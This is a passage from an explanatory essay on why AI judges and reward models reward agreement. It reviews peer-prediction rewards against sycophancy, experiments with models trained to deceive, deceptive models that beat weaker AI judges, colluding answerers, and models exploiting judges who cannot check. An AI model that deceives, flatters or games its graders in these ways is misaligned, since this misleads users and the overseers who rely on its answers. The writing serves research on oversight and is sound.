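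To test the rule as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, untruthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. A model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size, supplied the scores. The questions came from benchmarks in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than training on an AI judge's verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

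This is good evidence that a weak scorer can get a stronger model to stop lying. It is weaker evidence that the rule can help a model find the truth, because the model presumably knew many of the answers before the researchers taught it to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from copies instructed to deceive. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the scorer, and a wider gap generally helped. They suggest that a weak scorer depends more on the source's answer, because a capable one can work out much of the answer alone. A misleading answer would therefore do more damage to the weak scorer's predictions and get a much lower score.

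How well the scores track accuracy varies by subject and by scorer. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In another test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a scorer of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so the larger scorer tended to favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the scorer by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method as they recommend using it still requires a little verification.

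### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, apply Prelec's rule to sycophancy. One model writes 64 responses to the same prompt, and these serve as the respondents. The prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion about the answer. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers treat this prediction as an estimate of the share of the 64 responses that answer "true". Training then makes responses more likely if they score above the group's average, without using correct answers or preference labels.

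The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others, asking each with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points. The model had therefore become better at giving the answers it would have given without the opinion, rather than learning new facts about the questions.

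To find out which part of the reward was responsible, Mytsyk and colleagues trained the same model with parts of the reward removed, and then with other peer-prediction rules. They also trained it with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
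| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |
| Randomised Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 0 | −5 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

The truth serum did almost as well as rewarding correct answers, but with the information score alone, the model ended up giving nearly the same answer to every question. The information score depends on accurate predictions. Suppose 48 of the 64 responses repeat the user's opinion. If the group predicted that 80% would, a response that repeats it scores ln(0.75/0.8) = −0.06 and one that dissents scores ln(0.25/0.2) = 0.22. If the group predicted only 60%, repeating it scores 0.22 and dissenting scores −0.47, so training would make the model more sycophantic. The prediction score is meant to correct such errors.

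The comparison of rules is harder to interpret. The Peer Truth Serum requires no predictions. It rewards a response when its answer matches another's, and rewards it more if that answer has been rare. The two Robust versions both failed, although they have a stronger theoretical guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium in small groups. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers, which the Robust versions lack, is what reduces sycophancy. But they point out that the Robust versions' scores are also noisier, which could explain the failures. They also can't explain why the prediction score, which doesn't depend on which answer the response gives, works almost as well by itself. The training may therefore have worked for reasons outside the theory.

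The results for other models are mixed. The same training made no significant difference to how often Llama, Qwen and Gemma models changed their answers on the true/false test, though Qwen had less room to improve because it changed only 10% to begin with. In longer conversations, in which users pushed back repeatedly, all five trained models held their position for longer, three of them significantly. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Their method also takes about eighty times as much computation as Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning on examples with known answers, which reduced changed answers to 1%.

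### Honest answers can be wrong

These rules are meant to make answerers report what they believe, which may be false. Mytsyk and colleagues write that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the same reward would preserve the error.

Honesty is enough to remove sycophancy. A model that learned the pharmacist's warning from thousands of web pages, and repeats it because its evidence favours the warning, is mistaken but not sycophantic. The structural argument is likewise about an answerer that has better information than the judge and learns to withhold it. A reward that got the answerer to share that information would be an answer to the argument, even if the information were sometimes wrong.

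A reward for honesty, like one that corrects for the judge's prior, leaves the answerer only as accurate as its beliefs, and the scores alone might not show how accurate those are. A chatbot's sincerity is therefore little help to a user who needs to know whether to take extra precautions while on amoxicillin.

Economists face the same limit when they ask people what they would pay for things nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. They can't look up the right answer, so they test whether the responses are consistent with one another. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six language models a published survey about water quality and applied such tests. The two newest models passed every test of consistency with economic theory that the researchers could score. Alexander and Kling conclude only that those models' answers were coherent, since coherent answers can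 still be wrong.

It is also unclear what a language model's honest answer is. Mytsyk and colleagues assume that the model sometimes gives its own answer and sometimes substitutes the user's, and that these two processes are separate. Some of their transcripts fit this assumption, because the model reasons to one conclusion and then gives the opposite as its final answer. But if the user's opinion had also influenced the reasoning, the response would contain no separate honest answer for the reward to bring out.

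### Different worldviews and coordinated answers

Prelec's proof requires respondents to start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. This is easier to arrange with 64 responses from one model than with 64 people, because the same training produced all the responses, but it is harder with different models. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when models have different starting beliefs, provided there are many answering and scoring models and they come from the same varied population. A lie tailored to one scorer's beliefs then gains little from the other scorers. Qiu and colleagues' method resists deception less well outside science and mathematics, and they suspect this is because starting beliefs differ more there.

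Even when honesty is an equilibrium, it is never the only one. If every respondent swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, all the truth-serum scores would stay the same. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that no scoring rule can always make honesty score strictly higher than every other equilibrium, unless whoever runs it knows something about the respondents' shared starting beliefs. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a different rule for training language models without labels, but it has the same limitation, since a model that consistently relabels its answers can score as high as an honest one.

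This kind of swap is not much of a worry in practice. A language model starts out giving mostly honest answers, and Mytsyk and colleagues show that it would have to pass through less rewarding mixtures of honest and inverted answers to reach complete inversion.

Respondents are more likely to coordinate on something easy to see. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length and any spelling mistakes are visible at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades will match at least as well as if they had read the essays, and a rule that only compares grades can't distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues prove that when such a shared cue exists, no rule based on reports alone can guarantee that honest, careful grading is the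 equilibrium with the highest reward. The proof covers rules that work without advance knowledge of how the graders' observations are related.

For language models, the user's opinion is a cue of this kind. One rule that Gao and colleagues review rewards two respondents when they agree, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance, estimated from their answers to other questions. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and "yes" is correct for half the questions. If both are honest, they agree on 82% of the questions. Chance agreement is 50%, so they score 0.32 per question on average. If they both repeat the user's opinion instead, and users say "yes" half the time, they agree on every question and score 0.50, so the rule would reward them more for sycophancy than for honesty.

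A company could prevent this by hiding the user's opinion from the models, but the models could still coordinate on popular opinion, which is as easy to guess here as when a judge hides her views. If popular opinion were also "yes" half the time, always repeating it would earn the same 0.50.

The Bayesian Truth Serum avoids this trap. If all 64 responses repeat the user's opinion and predict that the others will too, the answer is exactly as common as expected and every response scores zero. But these scores don't discourage agreement, because training compares the responses in a group with one another, and a group with identical scores doesn't change the model. The method can therefore reduce sycophancy only while the model still disagrees with users some of the time.

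Qiu and colleagues found a related weakness when they varied how many of four models were deceptive. With one scorer, honest answers scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A smaller scorer performed better. They leave protection against collusion as an open problem.

### When models make the same mistakes

Coordination doesn't have to be deliberate. If several models have learned the same mistake, comparing their answers will not reveal it.

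Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested how much can be learned by polling language models. They took 25 answers to every question from each of five openly available models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The questions had two possible answers and covered common sense, reading, expert knowledge and future events. The researchers then chose a final answer by majority vote or by methods that used the models' stated confidence, their predictions of the vote, or a measure of surprise. None of the methods consistently beat taking a single answer, despite using 25 times as many. Combining all five models didn't help either. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, every method did about as well as chance.

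Denisov-Blanch and colleagues trace the failure to shared errors. When several models got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Having learned the same material explains only part of this agreement. The researchers also showed the models strings of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. Different models still tended to make the same choices, with correlations as high as 0.35, even though no choice was correct.

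Majority voting fails under these conditions for the same reason that pooling labels from raters with a shared misconception does. Rewarding surprise, however, can favour an answer that most respondents reject. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95% of people will agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for "no" is 8%, but 20% of people choose it, so "no" is surprisingly popular even though it is outvoted four to one.

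This works because some people know the answer and expect the others to get it wrong. Goel found signs that older language models contain something similar. He scored each possible answer by how much more probable the question made it, instead of by how probable it was overall. Asked which Dutch city is the seat of government, a model might lean towards Amsterdam because it is mentioned so often. The Hague is mentioned less, so the question raises its probability by a larger factor. With GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models, choosing answers this way raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points, though it didn't help in every category.

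The newer models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled rarely included an informed minority of this kind. On 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Every model by itself was right less than 30% of the time on these questions, so reversing almost any method would have done well. Still, the surprisingly popular method failed to pick out the truth where the models were most badly mistaken. The models were much better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying correct ones.

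These results are compatible with those of Mytsyk and colleagues. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used surprise to choose among answers from already-trained models, and tested whether the chosen answers were true. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to train a model, and mainly tested whether the model would keep its answer when a user disagreed. A reward for surprise may well make a model stick to what it believes but be of little use for finding out whether that belief is correct.

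### What remains of the claim that only verification works

Like correcting for the judge's prior, peer prediction is an exception to the claim that only verification removes the incentive to agree. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, when everyone else answers honestly, an answerer does worse by switching from an honest answer to the judge's opinion, and nobody needs to know the correct answer or what the judge thinks. The experiments suggest that rewards of this kind can work in training, at least for some models.

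A narrower claim still holds. Suppose a set of models would give the same answers and make the same predictions whether or not amoxicillin really weakened the pill, because they all learned the pharmacist's warning from the same sources. Any score calculated from those answers and predictions would also be the same in both cases, so no rule for comparing them could reward an answer more when it was correct than when it was wrong. To do that, the company would need information from outside the group, such as a clinical study or a model that had learned from independent evidence.

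Verification also makes it easier to rule out coordination. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using a trusted grader who can check a small share of the essays that students grade. Both reward students for agreeing with the trusted grader on checked essays. On unchecked essays, one uses peer prediction and the other gives every student the same flat reward. For every suitable peer prediction rule they examined, they prove that the flat reward needs fewer checks to make honest, careful grading each student's best choice, whatever the others do, than peer prediction needs to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward.

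Their result is about graders who need a reward to make an effort and might coordinate to avoid making one. Language models need no such reward, so peer prediction may be more useful in training than in a classroom. Even so, the researchers who trained models with the truth serum sometimes needed the correct answers to see whether it had worked. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a perfect score on their sycophancy test, because it never changes its answer under pressure. Two of their training runs collapsed in this way, and the researchers could tell only from the models' accuracy. In one of those runs, with a Phi-3 model, they used the correct answers to pick a version from before the collapse.

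## Whether real judges reward agreement because they cannot check

Judges may favour agreement because they can't check answers, because they are careless or because they enjoy being agreed with. Whether better labels would remove the incentive to agree depends on the reason. These explanations lead to different predictions, and researchers have tested several of them on people and AI models.

### What each explanation predicts

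Consider a judge who holds a false belief and compares two answers, a correct one that contradicts her and a wrong one that agrees with her. Let v be the probability that she can find out which is correct, and b the probability that she picks the agreeing answer regardless, because she likes it. If she relies on her belief whenever she can't check, she picks the wrong answer with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) = b + (1-b)(1-v)$$

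With b at 0.1, she picks the wrong answer 14.5% of the time on an easy question (v = 0.95), 55% of the time on a harder one (v = 0.5) and 82% of the time on a very hard one (v = 0.2). The increase comes from her inability to check. Any errors she still makes when v reaches 1 come from her liking for agreement.

A careless judge who picks at random adds noise to the labels but doesn't favour agreement. One who goes by her first impression because she can't be bothered to check behaves just like a judge who can't check, except that she would improve if someone gave her a reason to try.

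| | Judges can't check | Judges don't bother to check | Judges enjoy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| On easy questions | They rarely favour a wrong answer that agrees with them | They sometimes do | They sometimes do |
| Whose opinion they favour | Their own | Their own first impression | Their own, or the user's if they value supportive replies |
| If someone gives them the answer | The preference shrinks | It shrinks if they look | It persists |
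| If someone pays them to be accurate | It persists | It shrinks | It may shrink |

The overall rate at which judges prefer agreeing answers is a poor test of the first row. On easy questions the judge is usually right, so answers that agree with her are usually correct and should win. A better test looks at cases where she is wrong, which researchers can identify only if they know the correct answers themselves.

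### People judging research they can't verify

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how beliefs affect the evaluation of evidence. The researchers recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. They all read about two purported studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The researchers varied which research method went with which result, so a difference in quality between the methods couldn't explain the students' ratings. Both sides found the study that confirmed their opinion more convincing and thought its procedures were better.

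Bayes' rule can produce this disagreement between two unbiased readers of the same study. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and an opponent thinks there is only a 20% chance that it does. Both initially give the study a 60% chance of being reliable and assume that an unreliable study would find deterrence half the time. Under Merdes and colleagues' formula for updating trust in a source, a finding of deterrence should raise the supporter's trust in the study to 71% and lower the opponent's to 38%.

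The experiment's other main result is harder to defend. After reading both studies, the students reported that their opinions had become more extreme. In the simple model above, two equally credible studies with opposite findings cancel out, so the supporter should stay at 80% and the opponent at 20%. They could move further apart if each used their existing opinion twice, first to dismiss the contrary study and then to treat the other one as fresh support. Christensen's independence principle rules out this reasoning.

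Later research suggests that the effect on ratings, which is the one Bayes' rule can explain, is more dependable than the effect on opinions. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in which people read essays on two controversial issues, and found a substantial tendency to give higher ratings to essays they agreed with. But according to *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, moderate opinions seldom become more extreme after people read mixed evidence.

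Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and then judge them weaker. The extra scrutiny may be sensible. In the earlier example of a 70% accurate judge and a 90% accurate answerer, 7 of the 34 dissenting answers are wrong but only 3 of the 66 agreeing ones, so a judge with little time should check the dissenting answers first. But Edwards and Smith also found that the size and form of the effect depended on people's emotional conviction. If two people are equally sure of something, Bayes' rule gives no reason for the more emotional one to judge a contrary argument differently.

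Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before they read about it. Those who predicted correctly rated the study's methods more highly, as a Bayesian reader might. They also rated its findings as more important and more interesting. Those two ratings are harder to explain as judgements of plausibility, since people usually learn less from a result they already expected.

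Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested graduate students with scientific training and practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated studies higher when the results agreed with their beliefs. The difference was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. The structural claim would predict this, because a reader can compare a description of the randomisation with a known standard but has to estimate overall quality. Koehler concluded that the preference might be defensible by Bayes' rule, but also gave reasons why scientists shouldn't judge evidence this way.

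People may have pride at stake in a dispute about capital punishment or extrasensory perception, so a liking for validation could still explain part of these results. That explanation is less likely when the experimenter supplies the belief. In the experiment described in *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, one group read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another read evidence that they were warm-blooded. Few participants probably had much self-esteem invested in the question, yet each group came to believe strongly in the theory it had read about and then evaluated new data in light of it.

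These experiments make it likely that judges would favour agreement even if they didn't enjoy it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of checking, because none of them gave only some participants a way to find out the truth.

### Misconceptions of increasing difficulty

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied this question in AI training. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices between the replies.

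The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. The effects were modest, and no feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour. The crowdworkers wrote the users' side of these conversations themselves, so the regression can't show whether they favoured replies that matched the user because they wanted validation or because they thought the replies were true.

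In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers who had not written the prompts then chose between a reply that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The researchers had five people judge each pair and didn't let them use the internet or other fact-checking tools.

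The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023, assigned to each being true. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

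Both results fit the first prediction of the structural claim. The crowdworkers were not being flattered, and carelessness alone should have produced about as many mistakes on the easy misconceptions as on the hard ones. The researchers defined the hardest misconceptions as those Claude 2 was most inclined to accept as true. This makes the reward model's result more telling, because the reward model had probably been trained on much of the same text as Claude 2. It seems to have favoured sycophantic replies most where it was most likely to make the user's mistake.

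The researchers didn't ask the crowdworkers what they believed beforehand, so those who chose the sycophantic reply may not have already held the misconception. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and used another reward model to pick the best. A crowdworker with no opinion could have chosen the wrong reply because it seemed better argued.

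The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, shows how much difference persuasive writing can make. The judges had 3 to 10 minutes per task. RLHF increased the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

Vanity and carelessness are poor explanations for this increase. The judges were evaluating answers to other people's questions, and those who read the passages earned more for correct decisions. The judges also had the same time limit before and after RLHF, so the increase must have come mainly from changes in the answers. This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit judges who cannot check its answers, although these judges had few prior opinions for it to agree with.

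### Giving the judge the answer

If judges make mistakes because they can't check, giving them the correct answer should help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this with AI judges in *No Free Labels* (2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with full solutions. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark and had six language models answer all 200. Human experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect.

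Five of the models also graded the answers, each under three main conditions: with no solution, with its own solution, and with a solution written or corrected by a person. The table shows how closely the AI judges agreed with the experts about which of two answers was correct, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

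| AI judge | Questions it could answer: no solution / its own / human | Questions it couldn't answer: no solution / its own / human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

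Without a solution, every judge was much worse at grading answers to the questions it couldn't answer itself. Giving the judges a human-written solution recovered most of the loss. These questions may also have been harder to grade for other reasons, but if so, the solution shouldn't have made such a large difference.

The results with the judges' own solutions come closest in this experiment to testing prior belief. Writing out a solution and grading against it makes a judge rely more on its existing beliefs. Doing so improved every judge's grading on questions it had answered correctly. On questions the judges had answered wrongly, it improved no judge's grading and made four of the five slightly worse, though some of these changes are within the margin of error. A judge that grades by its own beliefs should show this pattern.

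Krumdick and colleagues also found that a weak judge with a good solution could beat a strong judge without one. When the judges marked one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human solutions reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. Qwen is a much smaller model, and it answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 68%. The gap was small when the judges had to choose between two answers. Qwen scored 0.85 and GPT-4o 0.82 on F1, another measure of grading accuracy.

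This comparison comes close to a direct test of why judges go wrong. GPT-4o had more knowledge and general ability, and there is no reason to think that Qwen was more careful or less biased toward agreement. Qwen's one advantage was access to the correct answer, which was enough to make it the better judge. Comparing the same judge with and without a solution is an even cleaner test, because the judge, the questions and the answers being judged all stay the same.

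Krumdick and colleagues still tested only the judges' accuracy and didn't measure how often a judge preferred a wrong answer because it matched its own. Inability to check also doesn't explain every error. Even on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, giving it a human-written solution raised its kappa from 0.46 to 0.59 when it marked answers one at a time. The human experts also used the human-written solutions when marking answers, which may have brought the judges' verdicts closer to theirs.

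*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI judge that assessed 500 pairs. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of the improvement with the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer often repeats the reference and is then easy to recognise.

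A reference answer helps a judge less when many different answers would be acceptable. On a summarising task, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found signs that a reference summary led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors, though the result depended on the scoring method. A reference summary is only one of many good summaries, so a sentence that differs from it may still be right. Judges can therefore make a new kind of error if a company gives them a model answer to an open-ended question and tells them to treat it as the standard.

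### When the judge doesn't believe the answer key

A solution helps only if it is correct and the judge accepts it. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges solutions deliberately edited to be wrong, the judges' average kappa fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no solution. Errors also occur by accident. Of the 40 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

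Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether AI judges follow an answer key or their own beliefs. They told 13 models to grade answers only by whether they matched the reference, then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. In one example, a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge following the instructions should then pass an answer naming Joyce John II and fail one naming Buffon.

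Many judges didn't follow the instruction. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references but only 49.8% with the replacements, when rejecting every answer would have scored 50%. The judges' most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. But the drop in accuracy varied by model. Accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% for GPT-5, a newer model. For Qwen-3-30B, it fell from 99.0% to 85.2% in the reasoning version and from 98.6% to 49.3% in the ordinary version.

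This is strong evidence that a judge's own belief can affect its verdict even when it has an answer to check against. The judges disobeyed their instructions, but they were not necessarily unreasonable. An answer key that names a non-footballer as the best goalkeeper deserves doubt. On Bovens and Hartmann's account of testimony, a judge should trust the key less when its answer is less plausible. Lee and colleagues found that absurd replacements generally reduced accuracy more than plausible ones did.

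Lee and colleagues also tested questions that a judge had got wrong, using the judge's own answer as the replacement reference. The gap in judging accuracy between the original and replacement references then almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues conclude that the failures come from conflicts between the reference and the judge's beliefs, but on these questions the judges applied the correct reference about as accurately as the replacement, even though the correct one conflicted with their answers. The judges had probably been unsure of their wrong answers and gave them up easily. This would also explain why correct solutions helped Krumdick and colleagues' judges so much on questions they couldn't answer.

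A company that wants to stop judges from rewarding agreement can give them a correct answer key, which seems to work well when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. It may work less well when the judge is confidently mistaken, as it might be about a popular misconception that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

### Agreement on questions with known answers

The main evidence against the structural claim is that reward models often favour agreement on questions whose answers are easy to look up. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, found this preference on 30 to 40% of factual prompts. If inability to check were the only cause, we might expect the preference to disappear on such questions.

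However, a reward model can't look anything up, so it may be no more able to check a trivia answer than the contractor is to check a claim about antibiotics. The judge's own knowledge matters more than whether the question has a known answer.

Better evidence comes from cases in which the judge seemed able to identify the correct answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, one of the reward models in *One Bias After Another* stopped favouring the correct answer about three quarters of the time. A reasonable judge should give some weight to the user's opinion. But if she is 90% sure of an answer, and a user who is right 70% of the time independently disagrees, she should still be 79% sure. So unless the reward model was very uncertain about the mathematics, or had good evidence that users were more reliable, it gave their opinions too much weight. That looks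 more like a learned tendency to reward agreement with users than an inability to tell which answer was right.

Two other results from Sharma and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across all 266 misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored sycophantic replies above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. Claude 2 rated many of these misconceptions as unlikely to be true, so the reward model must often have been rewarding something other than plausibility, such as detail or persuasive writing.

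The researchers also put a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful replies and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic replies. The exchange contained no information about the misconceptions, so the reward model must already have had some unused ability to tell truth from error. An inability to check therefore can't explain the sycophancy that the exchange removed.

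Asking the reward model for the truth reduced sycophancy somewhat, but the model still fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers used the ordinary reward model to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model they had told to be sycophantic, and about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. The ideal judge would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably not to zero because some sets of replies contained no truthful one.

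The human datasets are inconclusive. If judges were mainly careless, they should favour agreement less when the stakes are higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, from low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the preference for agreeable replies fell from 12.5 to 2.9 percentage points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena. Their division of claims into valid and invalid doesn't resolve the question either, because an AI model graded the claims. If the model shared a misconception with the human judges, it would have recorded their mistake as proper support for a valid claim.

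### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would randomly assign both what judges believe and whether they have the answer. Krumdick and colleagues varied only whether judges had the answer, while the dinosaur experiment varied belief without offering anyone the answer.

The researchers could choose a question that has a settled answer but on which few people have an opinion, such as whether two uncommon drugs interact. They would tell half the judges that the drugs do interact and the other half that they don't, each time citing a source that is right 70% of the time. Every judge would then choose between two equally well-written answers, one saying yes and the other no. A random half of each group could also open a page with the verified answer. Suppose that the correct answer is no and that the judges choose as follows:

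| | Told yes: share choosing yes | Told no: share choosing yes | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the answer | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Access to the answer | 13% | 3% | 10 points |

In this invented result, access to the page reduces the effect of belief from 50 points to 10, so the judges' inability to check accounts for 40 of those points. The remaining 10 might come from carelessness, distrust of the page or a liking for agreement. The researchers could narrow this down by recording who opened the page and by paying some judges for accuracy. They could also add a user's opinion to the prompt, again chosen at random, to see whether judges follow the user or their own belief.

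To find out whether judges give their beliefs too much weight, the researchers would need to show some judges a single answer and ask how likely it is to be correct. The choices between two answers wouldn't show this, because even a slight leaning can decide them. If the judges know that the answerer is right 90% of the time and errs independently of their source, the correct figures are those from the earlier example, 95.5% for an agreeing answer and 79.4% for a dissenting one. A gap of about 16 points would suggest that the judges were reasoning well, and a much larger gap would be evidence of bias.

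The experiment would be easier to run on AI judges. Researchers could train copies of one model on opposite versions of an invented fact and put the verified answer in some of the prompts. They could then train a separate reward model on each group's labels and test it on new questions to measure how much of the judges' preference for agreement it had learned.

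## How much verification is enough

A company can usually check some answers without checking all of them. It could pay a pharmacologist to verify some answers and leave the contractor to judge the rest by plausibility. What the model learns then depends on how often the pharmacologist checks an answer and how much each check counts towards the reward.

### Calculating the share

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The judge thinks A is 70% likely to be correct. The answerer knows this, has allowed for it, and is still 95% sure of B. The company checks a randomly chosen fraction m of answers and scores them 1 if they are correct and 0 if they are wrong. The judge scores the others by her own probabilities, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. The answerer can expect these scores:

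$$E[A] = 0.7(1-m) + 0.05m, \qquad E[B] = 0.3(1-m) + 0.95m$$

Saying A scores 0.4 more than saying B when the answer isn't checked, and B scores 0.9 more than A on average when it is. If a fraction m of answers is checked, saying B is the better policy when 0.9m is greater than 0.4(1 − m), or when m exceeds 0.4/1.3, about 31%.

The company can also make a checked answer count for more than an unchecked one. Let w be that extra weight, g the gap between the judge's two probabilities (0.4 in the example) and d the gap between the answerer's (0.9). Honesty pays if

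$$m > \frac{g}{g + wd}$$

If checked answers count ten times as much, the threshold is 0.4/9.4, or about 4%.

| Judge's probability for A | Answerer's probability for B | Share to check, equal weight | Share to check, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 95% | 47% | 8% |
| 70% | 60% | 67% | 17% |
| 90% | 60% | 80% | 29% |

The company has to check more answers when the judge is more confident or the answerer is less confident. The last two rows are less worrying than they look, because an answerer that is only 60% sure of B still expects to be right 40% of the time if it says A. The company can check fewer answers if the judge gives the answerer credit for a good record. In the earlier example, a judge scored agreement at 0.955 and dissent at 0.794. With that smaller gap, checking 15% of answers at equal weight would keep an answerer honest if it was 95% sure.

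Weighting checked answers heavily makes training noisier. If the company checks 5% of answers at tenfold weight, B earns 0.76 on average and A earns 0.69, but a B answer usually earns 0.3 and occasionally earns 10. The model would have to try each answer about 900 times before the difference between the averages was as large as its standard error. Training can pool this evidence across many questions, but the checks still take longer to have a reliable effect if the company checks very few answers.

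### A threshold tested in training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar threshold on small language models. In one task, a model had to decide whether a Python function was correct. If it answered that the function was buggy, it had to supply an input on which the function failed, which a program could check. No test could confirm an answer of "correct". The researchers gave a reward of b for every answer of "correct", including the wrong ones, and r for every bug report whose input made the function fail.

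Suppose a model reviewing a buggy function gets a reward r if it proves the bug with a working example, and a guaranteed reward b if it calls the function correct. If it finds a working example with probability p, trying to prove the bug earns pr on average, so the model should keep reporting bugs honestly if pr is greater than b. One of the coding models started with p at 0.735, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

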